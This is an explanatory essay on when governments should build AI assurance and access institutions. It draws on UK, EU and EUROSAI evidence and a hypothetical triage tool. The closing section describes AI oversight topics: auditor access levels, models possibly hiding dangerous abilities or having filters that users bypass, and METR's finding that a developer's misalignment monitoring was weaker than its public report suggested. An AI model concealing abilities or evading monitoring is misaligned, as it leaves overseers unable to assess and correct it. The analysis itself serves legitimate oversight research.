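# When governments should invest in AI assurance and access institutions

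## What AI assurance and access institutions are

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, so that others can rely on it. Governments can pay for bodies that do this work, and for arrangements that let outsiders inspect or use AI systems. They also have to decide when to pay, because a testing body that opens before AI is common in a field may have few systems to test and no settled way of testing them. If it opens late, a whole service may already depend on systems that no independent person has examined.

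Suppose a health ministry expects its hospitals to adopt an AI triage tool within three years. The tool would read a patient's symptoms and vital signs and suggest to the nurse how soon that patient needs care. The developers report good results, but no hospital in the country uses the tool yet. The country also has no agreed test for such products and few people who could write one. The ministry has to decide whether to fund a testing body now or wait until hospitals have some experience and testing methods have matured.

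Tools of this kind can help. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved*, summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which emergency department nurses using an AI tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. The English health service already faces a decision similar to the ministry's. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* describes a triage tool inside the NHS App that asks about symptoms and directs people to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care. It is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year of its announcement in July 2026, and every user of the app by April 2028. The trial took place at one Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, where the number of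 people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, noted that this figure had yet to appear in any independent publication and that health leaders doubted the evidence for the wider programme. Even if the figure is right, it does not measure how often the tool sends someone with a heart attack to a pharmacist, which an assurance body would try to find out.

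### Who checks whom

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into steps. Measuring means gathering data on how a system behaves. Evaluation means judging those data, for instance against a benchmark in a standard or in regulatory guidance. Communicating means putting the result in a form others can use, such as a report or a certificate. An assessor might run the triage tool on several thousand past cases with known outcomes, compare the share of missed emergencies with an agreed limit, check whether the tool does worse for some groups of patients, and write up the findings for hospital managers.

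An audit is an assessment of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone independent of it. A bias audit looks for unfairness in a system's inputs and outputs, while a compliance audit compares practice with law and internal policy. Some writers also call a company's assessment of itself an internal audit, but this lacks the independence that makes an audit useful to outsiders such as hospitals.

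There is no settled distinction between audit and assurance. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow one from accounting, in which audits mostly look for faults in a system's outcomes after its release, while assurance also covers the process that produced the system, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. They treat audit as one large part of assurance, and acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. Under their scheme, assurance of the triage tool would start well before the tool reached a ward, with interviews of managers, developers, nurses and patients. They have tried the scheme on only two systems, a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-assistance tool in a public agency, so the evidence that it works is early.

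Certification and accreditation are easy to confuse. A certificate is an assessor's written statement that a product, process or person meets stated requirements. Accreditation is a recognised authority's formal finding that an assessor is competent and impartial. For example, the firm that checks the triage tool and issues its certificate may itself have been checked and accredited by such an authority.

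In Britain the full chain would run roughly as follows. The developer builds the tool and tests it. A standards body, such as the British Standards Institution, brings experts together to agree on how to test such tools. An assessor independent of the developer applies the standard and issues a certificate if the tool passes. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the country's sole national accreditation body, examines the assessor rather than the tool. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, applies the law that determines which products need outside assessment and acts against products that fall short. The hospital relies on all of them but still has to monitor how the tool performs among its own patients.

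Some AI products can avoid most outside assessment. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory group that the MHRA set up in 2025, found that manufacturers themselves declare many AI-enabled devices to be Class I, the lowest-risk category (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility, post-market*). The manufacturer then registers the device instead of having an outside body assess it. The Commission concluded that some of these devices may need more oversight before hospitals use them.

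The supply of checkers is also weaker than its size suggests. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market survey by the British technology ministry, counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK. Of these, 225 were AI developers and only 84 were assurance specialists, and no certification scheme for AI assurance was fully active. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found some certificates of competence in AI assurance, but none from a UKAS-accredited organisation. UKAS was by then piloting accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate would show a hospital that the developer runs its organisation in an orderly way, but not how many emergencies the triage tool misses.

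### Two meanings of access

All of these checks require the assessor to see enough of the system. The UK government's roadmap lists what assessors may need: a statement of the system's purpose and limits, its inputs (including training data) and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, how it is monitored and updated, and the documents that describe its management. Depending on the service, assessors may need anything from "white box" access to the system's inner workings to a review of the documents alone. Developers often withhold information because training data are commercially sensitive, or because they do not know how much an assessor needs and fear revealing too much. For a triage tool, the training data would probably be patient records, so privacy law would also apply.

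People also use "access" to mean giving researchers, small firms and public bodies models and computing power they could not otherwise afford. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) surveys government programmes of this sort. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource offers researchers computing power, datasets and development tools, mostly donated by companies, including model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. New York State pays for a computing centre called Empire AI, and scientists at partner universities guide its technical decisions. Sitaraman and Parek exclude regulation from their definition of public AI because they regard building AI resources and governing AI as separate activities.

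An access institution is a body or legal arrangement that lets people outside the developer inspect AI systems, or lets them use models and computing power they could not otherwise obtain. A government can easily provide one kind of access and overlook the other. A university team with free use of a public supercomputer still cannot examine a hospital's triage tool unless the developer agrees or the law compels it. Conversely, an inspector with a legal right to examine the tool may lack the computing power to rerun the developer's tests. When companies donate models or computing power, researchers come to depend on firms whose products they may want to criticise.

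### Capacity, powers and duties

A government that acts early can spend money on capacity, grant legal powers to a public body, or impose duties on companies. Capacity means staff, test data, laboratories and research into methods. Britain's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which the UK government announced in its roadmap, is spending of this kind. Powers let a public body do things such as demand documents, inspect a system or fine a manufacturer. Duties require companies to do things such as test a product before sale or report its failures. In 2024 the British government said it intended to impose duties, in the form of binding requirements, on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems, as DSIT recorded.

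The National Commission's recommendations for health care draw on all of these. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026), the Commission wants the regulator to authorise new models in stages, with close supervision before fuller authorisation. It also wants monitoring throughout a device's working life and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. But for Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the charity that did research for the Commission, the real test is whether the health service has the capacity, skills and systems to put AI into use and monitor it safely at the necessary scale.

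The right time to act differs among the three because different people bear the costs and some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Capacity has a long lead time, which is the gap between the decision to build an institution and when it can do its job. If the ministry hires a dozen testers two years too soon, it loses two years of their salaries, less the value of whatever they learn or do for other public bodies in the meantime. Because this loss is limited, early spending on capacity is comparatively easy to defend.

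Unused legal powers cost little, but they usually require legislation, and parliament may not have time to pass it when a ministry finds it needs them. The ministry therefore has a reason to ask for them early. That reason is weaker if lawmakers do not yet know what the regulator will need to see, since they may draft the powers too narrowly, or so broadly that developers stay away.

Duties are the hardest to time. They cost companies money from the first day, including small companies, and a company cannot comply with a requirement that nobody has defined. If the ministry demanded an accredited certificate for every triage tool before any assessor had a recognised method, its hospitals would get either no tools or certificates that meant little. A duty to report serious errors is much less demanding. It needs a form, a definition of "serious" and somebody to read the reports, so it could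 reasonably begin with the first hospital.

### What "ahead of adoption" means now

More than a billion people already use AI, so governments can get ahead of adoption only in particular fields, and often only for particular uses within a field. For the purpose of timing, a field has adopted AI when its organisations routinely let it shape the decisions the field is responsible for, such as which patient sees a doctor first, who receives a benefit, or whom the police investigate. Autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, raise the same issue wherever someone lets them spend money or change records. Governments may still have time to build assurance and access institutions before AI is adopted for these high-stakes uses.

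AI use is spreading unevenly. According to OECD (2026), 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023. The 2025 share was 52.0% among large firms, 17.4% among small ones, and 57.3% in the information and communications industry. Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. In 2025, 36.8% of people in OECD countries used generative AI tools, according to OECD data reported by ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank.

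Such numbers depend heavily on what counts as use. In the OECD data, Finland is in a group of Nordic countries where a little over 35% of firms use AI. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports a study that put adoption in Finland above 80%, though only 7% of all the firms in that study called their use significant. The two surveys almost certainly measured different things, and neither would help the health ministry much.

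In an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 US doctors in January and February 2026, 81% said they used AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023 (HIT Consultant, 2026). Adoption varies by use, however, so a new testing body would not necessarily come too late for all of medicine. In a separate survey of executives at 120 US health systems, the leading use was clinical note-taking, at 68%. Note-taking and triage also differ in regulation. The MHRA has confirmed, HTN reports, that some products that only transcribe or summarise consultations are not medical devices under current British rules. A ministry that wanted to assess note-taking tools before hospitals adopted them is probably too late, but there is still some time before April 2028 to assess triage through the NHS App.

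### The case for building early and the case for waiting

Those who want governments to build early argue that AI adoption depends on institutions people can trust. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* argues that the use of AI is outpacing trust in it, and urges policymakers to invest in assurance as a whole as well as in its separate parts, including access for outside assessors. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, similarly argues that much of the innovation people hope for cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate and evaluate AI. A body that takes years to become competent also has to start years before anyone needs it. Advocates of building early also fear that a visible harm could reduce trust in systems that did not cause it. For example, if one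 triage tool misses a run of strokes, patients may refuse good tools too. They add that faults are cheaper to fix before thousands of staff have arranged their work around a product.

Those who would wait reply that an institution cannot develop faster than its complementary capacity, meaning the standards, test methods, skilled people, access and demand that it needs from outside itself. The UK government takes this view in its roadmap. It judged that setting up a regulated professional body for AI assurance straight away "may be premature", and that the market was not mature enough to benefit fully from process certification or accreditation. Certifying methods while experts still disagree about them could suggest a consensus that does not exist, and make it harder for firms to change their methods as practice improves. Demand may also be low at first. DSIT describes assurance as a derivative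 product, whose uptake grows with the use of AI, so a testing body may have few clients until hospitals start buying AI. Economists use the term "option value of waiting" for the gain from delaying a costly, hard-to-reverse decision until more is known. People who hold this view need not oppose all early spending. The UK government put off accreditation but committed the £11 million to new assurance methods in the same roadmap.

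## What an assurance institution needs before it can work

An assurance body needs standards, test methods, skilled people, access and demand, but these can develop at different times. What the health ministry's testing body could usefully do in its first years depends on which of them it lacks.

### Five things the body cannot supply alone

A technical standard is a written agreement on what a product or process must achieve, or on how to measure it. Without a standard for triage tools, the testing body could still run a tool on past cases and report that it missed, say, three heart attacks in every hundred, which would be useful to a hospital manager. But a certificate would mean little, because nobody would have agreed how many misses are too many, and another assessor might count them differently. In its assurance roadmap of September 2025, the UK government said that technical standards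 for AI were still developing, so it was unclear what requirements AI systems or their assessors had to meet. A body in this position can publish findings, advise buyers and help to write the missing standard.

An assurance institution needs test methods as well as standards, because a standard can require something that nobody yet knows how to measure. For example, a standard might require a triage tool to work equally well for all groups of patients. If the test records include only forty people from one group, and only two of them had strokes, any result for that group would be too uncertain to be much use. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains that besides a score on a dataset, a prospective user needs to know the conditions of the test, the uncertainty in the result, and how far it holds in their own setting. A tool that did well on records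 from a city teaching hospital may do worse in a rural clinic whose nurses record fewer vital signs.

An assurance body that lacks good methods can still read documents, interview developers and check that someone is responsible for errors, as long as it tells hospitals that this is all it has done. Using bad methods may do more damage than using none. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

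Skilled people are hard to find because the work draws on several fields. For the roadmap, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, helped the government study what AI auditors need to know. They have to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance, and they need to know the sector they work in. People who audit governance need leadership skills and a grasp of strategy, while people who test models need a deep knowledge of complex AI systems. *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, quotes one speaker as saying, "There's no university course for this." Assurance firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use to them.

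An assurance institution with too few experts can work through a checklist, but it will probably not notice what the checklist leaves out. It could hire contractors instead, but in a small field many of them would come from the firms it has to judge or from those firms' competitors.

An assessor who can't see inside a triage tool can still test it by entering invented patients and recording its advice. This will reveal some errors, but not whether the developer tested the tool on the same cases used to train it, which would make the published results look far too good. One remedy is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an outsider can examine a system without taking sensitive material away. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests the most capable AI models, has piloted enclaves with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

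An assurance institution also needs clients. Without them, even a testing body with good methods gets little practice and no fees. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes demand as real and growing: investors ask for assurance evidence before they invest, insurers consider it when they decide on cover, and purchasing departments have begun to write AI governance into contracts. techUK is the British technology industry's trade association, and its members both sell and buy assurance, so it has reason to be optimistic. But it also reports that there is not yet a profession that can credibly meet this demand.

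Gaps in demand and access are easier to close than gaps in standards and methods. The ministry can create demand by requiring its own hospitals to ask for a test report before they buy, and it can obtain access by law or by contract. Standards and methods depend on experts reaching agreement, which extra funding can speed up only to a limited extent. Gaps in standards and methods also do the most harm if a body ignores them and issues certificates anyway.

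### The argument for waiting

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An assurance body is only as good as the standards, methods, people, access and demand that it draws on.
2. In most fields of AI, these are not ready.
3. They will develop as the use of AI grows, whether or not the government has set up a body.
4. A body that opens too soon does harm. It fixes bad standards in place, issues empty certificates and ties up scarce experts.

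It follows that the ministry should wait.

Few people dispute that an assurance body depends on complements such as standards and skills, though the dependence is strictest for a body that gives verdicts. A team that studies how triage tools fail can do good work without a standard. The case for waiting also requires both that standards and skills will develop without help and that a body set up too early does harm. Waiting brings the right moment no closer if standards and skills need help to develop. And if an early body does no harm, the ministry risks only the cost of running it, so it mainly has to decide whether it can afford that.

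The worry about bad standards is lock-in, the difficulty of changing a standard, body or rule once others have adapted to it. If the first standard for triage tools measured only the average error, developers would build for a low average, hospitals would write the figure into their contracts, and assessors would train their staff to calculate it. Anyone who later wanted to count missed strokes separately would have to persuade all of them to change.

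### Britain's judgement of readiness

There is strong evidence that the complements were not ready in 2025, and much of it comes from the UK government, which wanted the assurance industry to grow. Its roadmap compared three ways to raise the quality of assurance, by giving a mark of quality to people, processes or firms. The government left the certification of AI products, such as the triage tool, out of the comparison.

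Professional certification would show that an individual had the knowledge to do the job. Professional registration would be stricter, with an authority assessing each person's skills and experience against professional standards, as happens in dentistry and law. The government thought this route had the greatest potential in the near term. There was a precedent in a related field, where the UK Cyber Security Council had already written a standard of competence. But a profession needs qualifications and training courses to support it, and the boundaries of the AI assurance profession were unclear because data scientists, security specialists and privacy lawyers all do parts of the work. The government therefore judged a regulated body premature and suggested starting with auditing, which was relatively mature.

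Process certification would apply to a particular procedure, such as a bias audit. The British Standards Institution already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, using an international standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to measure bias. A hospital could one day use a certificate against that standard as evidence that an audit was repeatable. The government objected to moving quickly because few firms had adopted the relevant standards, and because assessors often combine procedures differently for each client, so a certificate for one procedure might reveal little about the whole job. It also objected that certification is slow and expensive. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Many firms stayed out of the scheme because of the cost, and approval took six months to a year on average, by which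 time an AI developer may have replaced its model.

Accreditation would apply to the assurance firm. Firms offered such varied services that it was hard to write requirements to suit them all, and there were few standards to accredit them against. For the time being, the government saw most promise in accrediting the bodies that certify management systems.

At about the time of the roadmap, however, UKAS reported that seven certification bodies were close to accreditation for certifying AI management systems and that twelve more were applying. Its assessors were watching the applicants at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. So checks on how a company manages AI were much closer to ready than checks on how its AI systems perform.

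### What came of the roadmap by late 2026

Besides the £11 million innovation fund, the roadmap promised a consortium to prepare for a profession in AI assurance. The consortium started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. It is led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, and its members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium should produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and a statement of what information different kinds of assurance require in its first year. It will also make recommendations on data standards and on the path to a recognised profession. This work was still under way in September 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026) noted that the field had no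 agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

If the consortium keeps to its timetable, its first results will arrive in mid-2027, almost two years after the roadmap. A certification scheme for auditors would come later. The NHS App's triage tool is due to reach every user in April 2028.

Most of the visible spending on methods has gone to a single laboratory. In January 2026 the government signed a four-year contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to run a Centre for AI Measurement. The public contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values it at £10.5 million before tax. The Centre is meant to speed up the development of testing tools, research good practice in evaluation, help companies validate their assurance products and share what it learns. NPL called it a cornerstone of the innovation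 fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* described it as part of the fund's £11 million. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, only about £500,000 remains for everyone else. Neither the notice nor NPL's announcement gives a breakdown.

The fund's open competition has moved slowly. A first round of applications was due in spring 2026 under the roadmap. In July 2026, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active and said it would support research, pilot projects and prototypes. techUK's programme for its late-September event still included the question of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

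DSIT awarded the contract to NPL without a competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative supplier. This supports the claim that capacity is scarce. The case also gives some idea of how long setup takes under good conditions, since NPL already had a campus, an AI department and decades of experience in measurement. Even so, a year after the roadmap NPL was still asking assurance firms, regulators and users which testing problems the Centre should take on first, in a call for evidence that closed on 9 October 2026. It scheduled the official launch for 10 November, fourteen months after the government announced the fund. A ministry starting a laboratory from nothing would surely need longer.

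Some people hold roles in more than one of these bodies. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, sits on the consortium and is also NPL's strategic adviser on AI. Adam Leon Smith, also on the consortium, chairs an international group on AI quality, is deputy chair of the national AI standards committee and has led standards projects for the EU's AI Act, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. This overlap helps the bodies work together. It also suggests that the warning about tying up scarce experts is realistic, because every new committee is likely to call on the same small group, though two people are limited evidence about a whole field.

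### The European Union set the dates first

In its AI Act, which became law in 2024, the EU did what Britain had avoided and set start dates for legal duties before anyone had written the standards that would explain how to meet them. The heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for triaging emergency patients. Among other things, these providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and make human oversight possible.

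The Act states such duties in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give those who follow them a legal presumption of compliance. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method satisfies the law. This is inconvenient for a large firm with a legal department, but a start-up with one triage product might not be able to do it.

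The European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law a year later. With the standards unfinished, the EU passed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared.

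Keeping the old dates would have caused trouble for assessors as well as developers. For some biometric systems, the Act allows a provider to check its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before they are sold. Without those standards, more providers would have had to use notified bodies, which would themselves have had fewer standards to assess the products against.

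Defenders of the delay, including the Commission and many of the companies that had asked for a pause, argue that nobody can fairly enforce a duty while its meaning is unsettled. Companies would have paid to comply based on guesswork, then paid again when the standards came out. Authorities in different countries might have interpreted the same general wording differently.

Digital-rights groups opposed the change. People screened by an AI system for a job or a benefit have to wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection. Some of the loss is permanent, because the Act exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change them significantly. A later start lets more systems qualify for the exemption. Critics also object that regulated companies, whose employees do much of the work on standards committees, have less reason to hurry if slow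 drafting postpones the law. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where standards are late.

The critics are right about the harm to the public, and the fallback should have been used more. But keeping the August 2026 date for every duty is harder to defend, because many companies would have had no reliable way to show that they complied. It might have been better to start on time with duties that need little technical detail, such as keeping records and naming a responsible person, and to postpone those that depend on measurement.

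The EU's experience supports part of the claim that early action does harm. The EU scheduled the duties too early, which caused confusion and lost time, and probably made its next deadline less credible. But lawmakers moved the dates before the duties took effect, so the EU did not end up with entrenched bad standards or many meaningless certificates. The problems did not come from hiring testers or funding laboratories too soon. Doing more of both from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, would probably have made the standards easier to write.

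### Whether the missing parts develop unaided

The case for waiting also depends on standards, methods and skills appearing as the use of AI grows. The British government agreed that much was not ready, but it did not expect the market to supply all of it. In the same roadmap, it said that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods were weak and that outside assessors often know too little about how AI systems are made to invent better tests. It had already funded some methods itself through a competition that ended in March 2025, which spent a little over £500,000 on four teams with new ways of auditing AI for bias in health care, recruitment, finance and higher education. Their solutions are now public. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot in February 2025 that pairs assurance firms with organisations deploying generative AI, so that both can work out how to test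 it and record what they learn.

AISI is the best-known case of an institution that made some of what it needed itself. When the British government founded it in November 2023, no recognised standard existed for testing the most capable models, and few people outside the companies that built them had done such work. AISI wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and released it for free in 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, specifies how the model should attempt them and chooses a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the test and keeps a record, which makes the test easier for someone else to repeat. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, including some in the United States. A new assurance firm can build on it and save the cost of writing its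 own software.

Shared methods were slow to follow. Governments set up an international network of such institutes in 2024, and it now has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. In July 2026 the network completed its first document on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October the British government gave AISI a further £120 million. AISI began without standards, but its work with this money includes developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

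The evidence that AISI has increased the number of experts is weaker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than private companies, but hiring experts from other employers does not by itself create more of them. Showing that AISI does so would require tracking its staff's careers and counting those who learned to evaluate models there. Elsewhere in government, there are individual examples of people who held public jobs in the field before it had a recognised profession. Stacie Hoffmann, who heads the Centre for AI Measurement, used to lead on digital standards at DSIT, and Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, a former senior official on AI assurance at DSIT, now directs AI assurance at a private consultancy.

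People who favour waiting reply, with good reason, that a certifier has duties a research team does not. Researchers can and should change a test when they find a flaw in it, but a certifier has to apply the same test to every applicant, explain a refusal and defend the decision if the company appeals. Its mistakes also do more harm, since a hospital may buy a triage tool because of the certificate. AISI has no such duties. Its remit covers the security risks of advanced AI, so it would not examine a triage tool for missed strokes. It also relies on the goodwill of the developers whose models it tests, which would make it hard for a certifier to persuade anyone that it was impartial.

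Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, want AISI to do more for the assurance industry. They accept that this would go beyond its present remit and need a political decision. In their plan, AISI would maintain the tools and help set requirements for firms that evaluate models in sensitive fields such as critical infrastructure, and UKAS would decide which firms met those requirements. This division is sensible because it would keep AISI's researchers out of judging firms while letting UKAS draw on what they know.

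They also hope that Inspect will become the industry standard, which brings back the worry about lock-in. If every assessor uses the same software, a flaw in how it scores answers will appear in everyone's results. Inspect is at least open source, so anyone can examine and change it, which is seldom true of a statute or a certification scheme. Early research still seems much easier to revise than early certification. AISI's success is therefore a reason for the health ministry to hire testers early, but not to let them issue certificates in their first year.

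### Readiness in twelve countries

Britain started with an unusually large assurance industry. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) covers a wider range of governments. EUROSAI is the European association of supreme audit institutions, the national offices that audit public spending. Twelve of these offices, in Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland, examined how well prepared their own governments were for AI. The Israeli office coordinated the work, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025.

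The offices voted to cover nine topics, including budgets, regulation, security, government projects and staff, and divided them into more than 92 shared questions. Answers were yes or no, numbers or descriptions, and the auditors sorted the descriptions into common categories to compare countries. Not every office got an answer to every question. Many of the percentages are based on five to eleven countries, so one government can change a result by ten or twenty points. The audit examined how ready governments are to use and oversee AI in general, and it did not test any assurance body.

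Every country that answered had a body responsible for overseeing AI rules, but only half of the ten that answered had published guidelines for using AI in government. EUROSAI concluded that countries had assigned responsibility before developing enough practical guidance, and that commitments to ethics often lacked consistent, testable assurance. Advocates of waiting warn of a similar outcome, in which an office has formal responsibility but few means of carrying it out.

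Money was part of the explanation. Five of eleven countries had a defined budget for AI. Where governments broke down their spending, computing infrastructure often took the largest share, 49% in one example, while regulation and governance were usually among the smaller items. These governments had mostly spent their money on other things, rather than trying and failing to build oversight early.

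People were the scarcest resource. All the countries reported a shortage of AI experts, and many were also short of researchers. Six governments described the challenges of the EU's AI Act, and one of them said it had trouble hiring specialists because they expected more than a state salary. Still, six of ten countries had started work on further guidelines because of the Act, which suggests that a legal duty can lead governments to build some of the capacity it requires, even when the date set for it turns out to be wrong.

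Meanwhile, public authorities were moving AI from pilots to full-scale projects, and many countries reported productivity gains. EUROSAI found that the authorities had not consistently built in ways to monitor results, and that their indicators often emphasized efficiency over service quality or risk. Assurance capacity had not begun to appear in most of these projects, which suggests that it does not grow naturally out of adoption.

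EUROSAI believes countries progress faster when strategy, money, data, skills and controls advance together. The audit cannot prove this, since richer and better-run states may do well at all five anyway. But EUROSAI's view fits what happened in Britain and the EU better than the idea that complements come before institutions. A shortage of experts is a weak reason for the health ministry to wait, because hospitals and developers will compete for the same people as they adopt AI, and the ministry may find them harder to hire in three years.

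## Access to AI systems and computing power, and when to secure it

Access is one of the easier gaps for a government to close, but the right time to secure it differs for inspection rights and computing power. The right to inspect AI systems is worth securing early because it is hard to arrange once something has gone wrong. Computers are expensive and go out of date within a few years, so a government that buys them before people are ready to use them wastes much of its money.

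### What an assessor can find out at each level of access

At the shallowest level of access, an assessor uses the public interface, the same screen or programming connection that customers use. Someone testing a triage tool could enter the same invented patient twice, changing only the sex, and see whether the advice changes. With enough pairs, the assessor can establish how the tool behaves on those inputs that week. But the assessor can't tell whether the developer will replace the model a month later, or whether a safe answer comes from the model itself or from a filter in front of it, which a determined user might get around.

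Deeper model access can include versions without filters, the model's internal calculations, or permission to retrain it. An assessor with this access can check whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned not to display it. For the triage tool, the assessor could compare old and new versions on the same patients and see how close each decision was. A tool that sends a patient home by a narrow margin deserves more attention than one that makes the right decision by a wide margin. But even with full access to a model, an assessor can't see how the company reacted when its own tests went badly.

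Some assessments require internal documents and logs. The documents can include unpublished test results and the company's internal reasons for releasing a product. Their weakness is that the people being assessed wrote most of them. Logs record what a system received, what it produced and when, which allows an assessor to reconstruct a particular failure. For example, an assessor could establish what advice a patient got on a particular night and which version of the tool gave it.

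Staff interviews can fill some of the gaps. An engineer may explain why the team dropped a test, or mention a problem that nobody wrote down. Interviews are also the quickest way to learn which documents are worth reading. But people forget things and protect their colleagues, so an assessor needs documents to check what they say.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of the most capable models are shallow and rely on public products and public information. When developers allow deeper access, they usually do so through private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

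Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the second, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for developers of the most capable models generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a government can fund research into them now but can't sensibly require them.

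### What assessors learned from withheld material

The best evidence on what deeper access adds comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose and has shared fuller versions with METR, which allows a comparison between what METR concluded and what the public could conclude from the published versions.

In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic left out of the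 public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

So someone who had only the public version could have reached the same verdict while trusting the monitoring too much. That matters for the next model because a system that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it gets stronger, whereas good monitoring might continue to work.

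Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Access to this one document was still enough to change the explanation for the low risk.

A second comparison concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The published sentence was defensible,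 but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its employees. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). For its assessment of research speed, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October.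 They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was still this uncertain after eleven weeks inside the company, partly because, it said, much of the evidence had several plausible readings.

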